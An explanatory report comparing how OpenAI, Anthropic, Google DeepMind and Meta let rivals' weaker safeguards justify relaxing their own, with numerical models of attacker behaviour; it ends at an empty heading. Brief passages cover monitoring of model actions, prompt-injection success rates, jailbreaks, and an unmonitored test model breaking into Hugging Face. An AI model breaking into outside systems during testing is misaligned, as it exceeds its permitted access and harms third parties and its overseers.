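# Matching a rival AI developer's safeguards versus relaxing them wholesale

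## What is a competitor-conditional safety clause?

A competitor-conditional safety clause is a term in an AI developer's safety policy that changes the developer's obligations depending on what its rivals do. Usually, the developer promises certain protections for a dangerous model but reserves the right to weaken them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections. Some clauses then let the developer drop its protections entirely, some let it only match the rival's, and others let it weaken them only if they remain stronger than the rival's.

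### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. Anthropic wrote its first in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) claimed that this policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a voluntary promise to publish frameworks. By November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. Most frameworks cover roughly the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

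Governments, including California's, have begun to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the level of protection still seems to be largely the developer's choice. When OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document showing how its practices fit Californian and European rules, it kept its own framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This matters for an escape clause because a company can release itself only from promises it made itself.

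A framework centers on what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A weak model needs little protection, so the developer can put off the expense until it has built a model that needs more.

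OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research). In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic technical training, in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

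OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction.

It is often hard to tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, but Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Under a competitor-conditional clause, a developer has to make the same judgement about a rival's model, on which it can usually run fewer tests.

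### Three kinds of safeguard

Safeguards are measures against misuse, against theft of the model, and against harmful action by the model itself.

Misuse is the familiar case, in which a person asks the model for help with a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards against this include classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block content related to chemical or biological weapons.

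Theft here means copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A thief can then run the model without the company's filters, so protections against misuse are much less effective if protection against theft is poor. OpenAI's framework requires strong multi-factor authentication and strict limits on which employees can access a High model.

The remaining danger is a model that does harm without anybody asking it to. One safeguard is a second AI system that watches the first one's actions and either blocks a suspicious step or passes it to a human. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what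 the model could do.

None of these measures is foolproof. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. Protection is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can lower it partially.

### Why a developer wants a way out

Safeguards use computing power, take time and drive away customers. OpenAI gave a figure for the computing power in August 2026, when it announced monitoring that checks its most capable models at every token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin gives the overhead as roughly 20% of compute. If that figure applies to a whole training run and two developers own identical data centres, a run that takes the unmonitored developer ten weeks takes the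 monitored one twelve.

Developers also lose time when they pause training. In the same period, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company described a further pause in September as coming "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

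Lost customers are harder to count. A filter that stops a would-be poisoner will also stop some chemists with legitimate questions, and identity checks put off people who have nothing to hide. Legitimate users pay for coding ability, but attackers want it too, so a developer that restricts it makes its product less useful to customers.

The commercial reason for an escape clause is that a rival without safeguards trains faster and wins customers who are annoyed by the careful developer's restrictions. OpenAI's framework gives a different reason, based on public safety. If another company's model already offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, an attacker can use that model, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. The two reasons are easy to confuse because the same release by a rival can create both. But a developer that has only lost customers has no safety argument for lowering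 its safeguards.

### How far down: three rules

We can rate each developer's safeguards on a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 100. This makes the rules easy to tell apart, but it is a simplification. Nobody can measure such a number for a real company, and a single number hides the difference between a developer with good security and poor monitoring and one with the reverse.

Suppose a developer's safeguards are at 80 when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 40. Wholesale relaxation lets the developer drop its requirement with no limit tied to the rival's level, so it could go as low as 0. Proportional matching lets it go only as low as the level the rival actually maintains, here 40. A stay-above rule requires it to remain more protective than the rival by a set margin after any reduction, so with a margin of 5 the lowest permitted level is 45.

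If the developer's safeguard level is *s*, the rival's is *r* and the margin is *m*, the lowest permitted level is 0 under wholesale relaxation, the smaller of *s* and *r* under proportional matching, and the smaller of *s* and *r + m* under a stay-above rule. The table shows these minimums for a developer at 80 with a margin of 5.

| Rival's level | Wholesale relaxation | Proportional matching | Stay-above rule |
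|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0 | 78 | 80 (no cut possible) |
| 70 | 0 | 70 | 75 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Wholesale relaxation is most disproportionate when the rival is only slightly worse. If a developer's safeguards score 80 and its rival's score 78, wholesale relaxation would allow a drop of 80 points in response to a gap of 2, which is hard to defend. If the rival scores 0, matching it allows the same drop as wholesale relaxation, except for any margin the developer keeps above the rival.

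The case in the bottom row is plausible. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If one of these models counts as the rival, the level of safeguards to match may be close to zero, whatever its developer intended.

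The figures in the table show how far a clause allows a developer to reduce its safeguards, but the developer doesn't have to go that far. One that could go to 40 may stay at 80, or stop at 65 because its own staff think 40 is reckless. Even under wholesale relaxation, a developer might cut very little. Outsiders cannot count on this restraint, so they have to judge the promise by the lowest level the developer could reach without breaking it.

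### The trigger and the size of the response

Every clause of this kind has to define a trigger and the size of the response. The trigger is the event that allows the developer to use the clause, such as a rival's release without comparable safeguards (safeguards that give equivalent protection, though not necessarily by the same means). The size of the response, which is the subject of this report, is how far the developer may then relax its own safeguards.

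A strict trigger is easy to confuse with a strict limit on how far safeguards may drop, because it can make a clause look cautious overall even when the permitted drop is large. In an invented example, developers A and B both start with safeguards at 80, relax them as far as their clauses allow when triggered, and recover fully when the year is over. A's strict trigger is met in one year out of ten, but its clause doesn't limit the drop, so its safeguards fall to 0. B's loose trigger is met in five years out of ten, but a stay-above rule stops the drop at 45. A's average level is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, and B's is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5.

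A looks better on average, but it spends one year in ten with a dangerous model and no safeguards. A's clause is better if harm is proportional to the missing protection, but B's is better if a single unprotected year is enough for a catastrophe. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for harms on the scale that frameworks address, so a strict trigger is a poor substitute for a limit on how far safeguards can drop.

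### Two opposed worries

Some people fear that an unconditional promise will not last. A study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights. The study does not show that competition caused the inconsistency.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that some of the protections it had laid out for its most capable future models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these protections loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it judged that this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless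 of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

If a developer does keep an unconditional promise, however, it slows down while its rival does not, and the company that spends least on protecting its models may end up with the most capable ones. On this view, a clause that openly states when the developer may relax its safeguards is better than an unconditional promise that the developer either quietly breaks or keeps and so loses its lead.

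The opposite fear is of a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safeguards one after another, each citing a rival's cut. Anthropic had hoped that its framework would start a race to the top, in which companies push one another to improve. Similar frameworks did spread quickly, which supports that hope somewhat if Anthropic's account of its own influence is right. But if companies copy one another's protections, they can presumably copy reductions too, and a competitor-conditional clause gives them a written excuse. The clause also weakens the promise before anybody uses it, because a government that reads it learns that the 80 holds only as long as every serious rival keeps up its own safeguards.

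OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a stay-above clause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it a day later. OpenAI had anticipated the objection and said it was promising to remain more protective than the rival in order to avoid a race to the bottom.

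## What do the developers' clauses allow today?

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards above its rival's. Until February 2026, Anthropic's terms let it lower its safeguards in response to rivals, with no lower limit. Anthropic now accepts heavier duties if its rivals are careful too.

### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

The clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under the heading "Marginal risk" (the risk one developer's model adds, given the risk that other models already pose). It covers the case where a rival might "develop or release" a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new text, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework also counts a model that the rival keeps in-house. Outside attackers can't use such a model unless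 they steal it, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its own filters had become pointless.

OpenAI may act only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so it can't cut its safeguards based on a rumour or a forecast. It has to establish at least that the rival's model reached the threshold and that the rival's safeguards fall short. It can test a released model for dangerous abilities, though with difficulty. But outsiders can see little of how a company guards its weights or monitors its models internally, so on a strict reading OpenAI could almost never confirm a shortfall there. OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would be rigorous enough, and section 4.3 gives no outside party a role in checking.

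Once it has confirmed the facts, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. "Could" makes the cut optional. "Accordingly" might mean "in proportion", so that a slightly careless rival would justify only a slight cut, or it might equally mean "in response". It would be unwise to rely on the word, since OpenAI states an explicit limit a few lines later.

The adjustment applies only "in that capability area", so a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not allow OpenAI to relax its cybersecurity safeguards. This limit matters because some safeguards serve several areas. OpenAI requires the same standard of security against theft for High models in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If its model were High in both biology and cybersecurity, and a rival released a model with poor biology filters, OpenAI could loosen its own biology filters but would have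 to keep its protection against theft, because the cybersecurity rule would still require it.

One of three conditions is that OpenAI must assess that the cut "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". "Overall" presumably refers to the combined risk from all developers' models, and it is debatable whether that is the right thing to measure. OpenAI makes the assessment itself and puts no number on "meaningfully". If the harm is 5,000 deaths, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance per year adds five expected deaths a year, and readers can't tell from the wording whether OpenAI would call that meaningful.

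OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It doesn't promise to name the rival or give the size of the cut, and it sets no date for the acknowledgement. Its announcement listed the acknowledgement among the steps it would take "first", which suggests that the public would hear before the change took effect, but the framework doesn't include that word.

Under the remaining condition, the stay-above rule, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that validates the claim, but it doesn't say with whom. The recipient matters because the public, a government agency and a panel of outside experts could each check different things, and a company can't safely publish the details of its own security.

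### What OpenAI leaves open

The largest omission is a minimum margin. Any margin above zero satisfies the wording, so against a rival at 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. But if OpenAI can estimate the rival's level only to within 10 points, a one-point margin is unreliable. OpenAI could put the rival at 40, cut its own safeguards from 80 to 41, and truthfully report that on its best estimate it remains more protective, even though the rival might be at 50.

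OpenAI gives no measure of comparability either. Its framework lists illustrative safeguards for its own models but no method for comparing them with another company's, which is hard even for a neutral party. A developer with better filters but worse security than its rival could argue that its safeguards are comparable or that they aren't.

The phrase "the other AI developer" is singular, which matters when there are several rivals. Suppose one rival maintains safeguards at 60 and another releases an equally dangerous model at 10. The second release triggers the clause, so OpenAI only has to stay above 10, even though a direct competitor maintains 60.

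OpenAI also sets no expiry date and no explicit duty to restore the safeguards it has cut. Its promise to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's may partly serve as such a duty. If the rival improves from 40 to 60, OpenAI would, on a natural reading, have to raise its own safeguards above 60. But on the same reading, OpenAI's minimum would fall if the rival dropped to 20. And if the rival withdraws its model, there is no level left to exceed, and OpenAI has not promised to return to 80.

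### A quieter route in the same framework

A rival's behaviour can affect OpenAI's safeguards under section 4.2 as well as section 4.3. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The grounds for that judgement include the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, which the group reviews together with "any public evidence" of the safeguards on those models.

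The conditions of section 4.3 don't apply here. The group can rely on public evidence, which is a weaker requirement than rigorous confirmation. OpenAI also doesn't promise to acknowledge the effect of the comparison or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If the group decided that a weaker filter was sufficient because a rival's unfiltered model was already available, OpenAI could deploy its own model without using section 4.3.

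This reading may be too suspicious. OpenAI doesn't say whether the baseline should lead to stronger or weaker safeguards, and the group might just as well ask for more protection in a more dangerous world. The group also only makes recommendations, while OpenAI's leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Still, outsiders would learn of such a judgement only from the reasoning OpenAI publishes with major deployments, which it may summarise or redact.

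A rival's release can affect OpenAI's safeguards, but not whether OpenAI's model counts as dangerous. In biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 does not change the capability threshold.

### Has OpenAI replaced the text?

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical. Section 4.3 explicitly covers Critical models, but OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard that it could lower. Its rule was to halt further development if a model became Critical before it had specified one.

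Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework and, in the same announcement, described the safeguards it required.

No replacement appears to have come out by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company now does at each stage of a model's life. Each model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These practices are stricter than those of 2025, but the post describes current practice and sets no new rule about rivals. Section 4.3 therefore seems to remain in force, though nobody outside the company can say whether the rewrite will keep it.

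### Anthropic's footnote

A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy qualified one of its rules with a clause that depended on what competitors did. Williams and Freund explain the rule in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide the protections that a capability level called for.

Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards (the tier above Anthropic's default protections) and the company could not implement them or an equivalent stopgap, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the failure was in security. It would also stop training models of equal or greater ability until the security was ready. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, so release from these requirements would have been a substantial benefit.

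Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another actor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, "such that their actions pose a serious risk for the world". The stated reason was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small.

Anthropic's footnote is a case of wholesale relaxation, because it set no lower limit and didn't promise even to match the rival. The trigger was fairly strict, though, since the rival had to pose a serious risk for the world, which a rival at 78 against Anthropic's 80 would hardly do. It was looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could act on what the rival was "on track" to do, before the rival had done anything. OpenAI also has to assess that a cut adds no meaningful risk, whereas Anthropic stated in advance that its share of the risk would be small. That is plausible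 for a modest cut beside a much worse rival, but Anthropic would have had to make the argument afresh for a cut all the way to 0.

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic had attached the footnote to the rule on policy changes, so it would presumably have had to follow that procedure to cut its safeguards. The board would have had to approve the new text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a say in Anthropic's governance, and Anthropic would have had to publish the text before it took effect. Anthropic thus gave the public a firmer promise about timing than OpenAI does now. Anthropic did not promise to restore the safeguards afterwards.

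Like OpenAI, Anthropic also had a less conspicuous way to relax its safeguards. One test of its ASL-3 safeguards was whether attackers could get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Once a rival had released an unguarded model, that model would be one of those tools, so weaker filters could pass the test.

The footnote probably dates from October 2024, since Anthropic's summaries of the key changes in the March and May 2025 versions of its policy don't mention it. The idea seems to be older. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

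Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post had done so, and recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's memory, but it fits Karnofsky's concession. A clause in a footnote has little effect on what people expect, even if it determines what the company may do.

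### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February dropped the footnote's approach. A table separates the company's plan from the industry recommendations, with one row for each dangerous capability. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

The gap between the two columns varies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections for models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and expects to meet the industry standard as well. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design novel weapons, Anthropic still plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses. It recommends security at about the level that RAND calls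 SL4, which should hold even against well-resourced attackers.

The gap is widest for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and published reports with outside review. These are mostly promises to do certain work. Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry on the resulting level of safety, and that it can make no guarantee. Its minimum commitments are therefore firmest for the least dangerous of these capabilities.

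Even Anthropic's recommendations depend on what rivals do. It recommends security that matches the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers in such a regime wouldn't need to guard against theft by one another, so if all the strongest developers joined one, each would need somewhat less protection.

### Appendix A, row by row

The terms about rivals are in the three rows of Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two rows concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

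The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The duty lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", so a competitor that catches up can end it, regardless of that competitor's safeguards.

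"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic must then meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and must delay here too if it falls short.

Anthropic's "general upleveling" clause applies to any model. If a competitor adopts a measure significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

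Anthropic leaves out the important case, in which several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no lead, and it cannot say that all its competitors have strong safety measures. Both duties that would delay its models lapse automatically, and its promise falls back to the company plan.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, Anthropic's own plan sets safeguards at 50 and two rivals with highly capable models both maintain 85. Anthropic then has to reach 85. If one rival slips to 78 and can no longer make a strong argument for safety, that duty lapses and Anthropic's minimum drops to 50. The minimum would also be 50 if that rival fell to 10. Under a stay-above rule with a margin of 5, a developer that started at 85 could drop to 83 in the first case and to 15 in the second. Anthropic's present arrangement therefore permits far too large a drop when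 a rival is slightly worse, but it works much better than OpenAI's when a rival has almost no safeguards.

The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it may lower its safeguards, so it has to keep them in place if it can't find out what a rival is doing. Anthropic's heavier duties begin only when it has clear or strong evidence, so without that evidence the lighter ones apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it may take precautions that Appendix A doesn't require, and that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too. Outsiders can't hold the company to that, but it does show that Anthropic thinks of these rows as a minimum.

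Anthropic's design has a clear advantage in restoring safeguards, because its duties depend on conditions that can return. If the careless rival improves enough to make a strong argument, Anthropic is again required to match its competitors and to delay until it has. OpenAI has no equivalent, unless the word "keep" implies one.

### What Anthropic must disclose

Anthropic has separate rules for arguments based on rivals' behaviour, which apply to the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little, it must set out what it knows about how competitors' models and protections compare with its own, and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage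 regulation.

If the argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Ordinarily, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have to approve it. The added approval is the strongest procedural check in any of these texts, because the two people who run the process can't complete it alone. But Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the role was major or only partial. The disclosures go in a periodic report, so the public may learn of a decision some months after Anthropic makes it, and parts of the report may be redacted.

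Anthropic promises to admit when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, whatever it concludes about its own share of that risk. This improves on the marginal argument alone, which a company could use to describe a dangerous model as nearly harmless. For smaller changes, Anthropic promises to track and report noteworthy departures from the protections a Risk Report describes, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting departures don't significantly increase risk.

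Version 3.4 still seemed to be current in mid-November 2026. Between February and July, Anthropic changed the definition of its automated-research threshold twice, which also changed the meaning of "highly capable". More changes may follow. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

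### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

On 19 November, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock-market listing. An AI system wrote the article for an editor to check, so it is weak evidence on the details. But it points to the likely explanation, which is a change in Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator.

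*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met.

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic relied on what it expects, citing future models and its overall rate of progress. It doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, but it calls that assessment uncertain.

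There is some outside evidence that the threshold was near. METR, a research group that had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by that date. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

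Anthropic therefore almost certainly activated the policy's row on automated research, which adds requirements for logs, security projects and external review. The November reports don't describe any relaxation.

It's harder to say whether Appendix A now applies. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if "it crosses the threshold", which describes a particular model, but Anthropic has met the threshold based on a trend. On a strict reading, Anthropic has no highly capable model yet, so the rows that depend on one don't apply yet. On a looser reading, a company that expects the doubling from its future models "will imminently develop" one, which is enough for the row on being in the lead to apply.

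Even then, a duty to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all close competitors have contained the risk. It would be surprising if it had either. Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. If neither condition holds, Anthropic has reached the most consequential threshold in its policy without triggering any duty to delay.

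### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer than OpenAI's and had almost none of its parts. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, since they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It didn't specify how many others had to fall short, or how far it might then relax its own safeguards.

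Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, made the comparison part of its definition of the highest risk class, which covered only models that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's might no longer do so uniquely, and the strictest rule, to stop development, might not apply. A rival could therefore move Meta's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this for biological and chemical capability by measuring it against the tools available in 2021 and 2023, respectively, though they may have changed their wording since.

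### Has any developer used such a clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. For section 4.3, this is evidence that OpenAI has not used the clause, since proper use requires a public acknowledgement. Any use of Anthropic's footnote would have shown up in the published policy, and the change log has no entry that cites a rival's conduct as grounds for lowering a particular safeguard. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

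The lack of announcements is much less informative about the less public routes, because the public might not know if OpenAI's advisory group had ever accepted a weaker safeguard because of a rival's model.

Developers have also reduced their commitments without relying on a clause about rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the threats in question didn't warrant that protection, and it didn't mention competitors.

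The rewrite of February 2026 went further, since it gave up an unconditional promise about absolute risk. Competition was the stated reason this time, but Anthropic didn't claim that any particular rival had crossed a threshold without safeguards. It used its power to amend the policy, with the board's approval. Every developer has that power, and a limit on how far safeguards may drop in response to a rival doesn't restrict it. The limit is still useful because a company that wants to go past it has to write a new policy and explain itself in public, and can't claim to be keeping its word by using an existing clause.

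The table sets out the terms by developer.

| Developer and text | Trigger | Limit on the drop | Disclosure | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 (April 2025, apparently still in force) | Rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | Must stay above the rival, by an unstated margin, in that capability area only, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Public acknowledgement, plus information to validate the stay-above claim | No expiry date or explicit duty; the floor may rise if the rival improves |
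| OpenAI, section 4.2 (same framework) | Review of other companies' deployments | Safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Reasoning published with major deployments, possibly with redactions | None |
| Anthropic, footnote (May 2025, replaced February 2026) | Another actor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and poses a serious risk for the world | None | Acknowledgement of overall risk; revised policy published in advance | None |
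| Anthropic, Appendix A (version 3.4, July 2026) | Heavier duties lapse if Anthropic loses its lead and a competitor lacks strong safety measures, or if evidence is missing | The company plan, whatever the rival's level | Four extra items in the Risk Report if the decision rests partly on marginal risk; board and Trust approval if that plays a major role | Duties return when the conditions hold again |
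| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Others fail to adopt similar measures | None stated | None attached to the clause | None stated |
| Meta (February 2025) | Another model already enables the same catastrophic scenario | Not a cut as such: the model may fall outside the strictest class | None attached to the comparison | None stated |

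## Does a less careful rival justify lowering safeguards, and how far?

A less careful rival can justify lowering some safeguards against misuse, but no lower than the rival's own level. Even then, lowering them is harmless only if attackers would have used the rival's model anyway. A less careful rival gives a developer little reason to relax its protection against theft or its control over its own models.

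### The argument as developers make it

One part of the argument is that safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can get the same help from another. OpenAI gives this reason for its clause, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for its old footnote. Anthropic now calls this a marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". As the word "unavoidably" suggests, the argument treats the rival's conduct as fixed.

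The other part concerns influence. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic used similar reasoning to judge that its own continued development passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do various beneficial things. At the time, Anthropic rated each of the catastrophic risks it prioritises as low or very low, so the benefits had little risk to outweigh.

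Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, and METR already suggested an escape clause in its introduction to the idea. A developer could keep building more capable models if it believed that the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

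Karnofsky now thinks this language was too dramatic, but he still holds that it isn't good to get responsible developers to slow down alone. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused in that period would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire. He also thinks that promising to pause made Anthropic's risk assessments worse. Staff knew the company might have to stop work if they declared a model over the next threshold, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

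All of this is about pauses and protections that a company can't build in time. Karnofsky doesn't argue that Anthropic should weaken a working filter because a rival's filter is worse. He says the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving forbidden help) than they would otherwise have been. His defence therefore supports excusing a developer from a target it can't meet, but doesn't establish how far a developer may relax its safeguards once it has met a target.

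### If every attacker picks the weakest model

How far a developer can lower its safeguards without causing harm depends on what attackers do. Suppose a model's harm rate is an attacker's chance of success using it, relative to using a model without safeguards. The rate falls linearly from 1 at safeguard level 0 to 0 at level 100, so it is 0.2 for a developer at 80 and 0.6 for a rival at 40. The risk is the average harm rate across all attackers.

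If every attacker finds and uses the weakest model, they all use the rival's, and the risk is 0.60. Lowering our own safeguards from 80 to the rival's level of 40 would leave the risk unchanged. At 39, attackers would switch to our model and the risk would rise to 0.61, and at 0 it would be 1.00. The argument therefore supports proportional matching but never wholesale relaxation.

Keeping a margin above the rival's safeguard level is still useful in this case. If we match it at exactly 40, attackers have no reason to prefer the rival's model, so some of them would use ours. The total harm would be the same, but we would have caused part of it. We might also have misjudged the rival. If its safeguards are really at 50 and we drop ours to 40, we raise the risk from 0.50 to 0.60.

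A developer can also misjudge its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. Contractors are unlikely to be attackers, so the lapse probably did little harm. But an attacker who looks for the weakest route into a model will find it, and a developer that believes its safeguards are at 80 may have a route at 0.

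### If harms add up

The opposite assumption is that attackers don't shop around, but use the assistant they already have or have heard of. If half of them use our model and half use the rival's, the risk is 0.40 with our safeguards at 80, 0.575 at 45, and 0.80 at 0.

Each point we cut from our safeguards adds 0.005 to the harm, whatever the rival's level. A cut from 80 to 45 adds the same harm whether the rival is at 10 or 90, so in this case the rival's carelessness is no reason to lower our safeguards.

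### The mixed case

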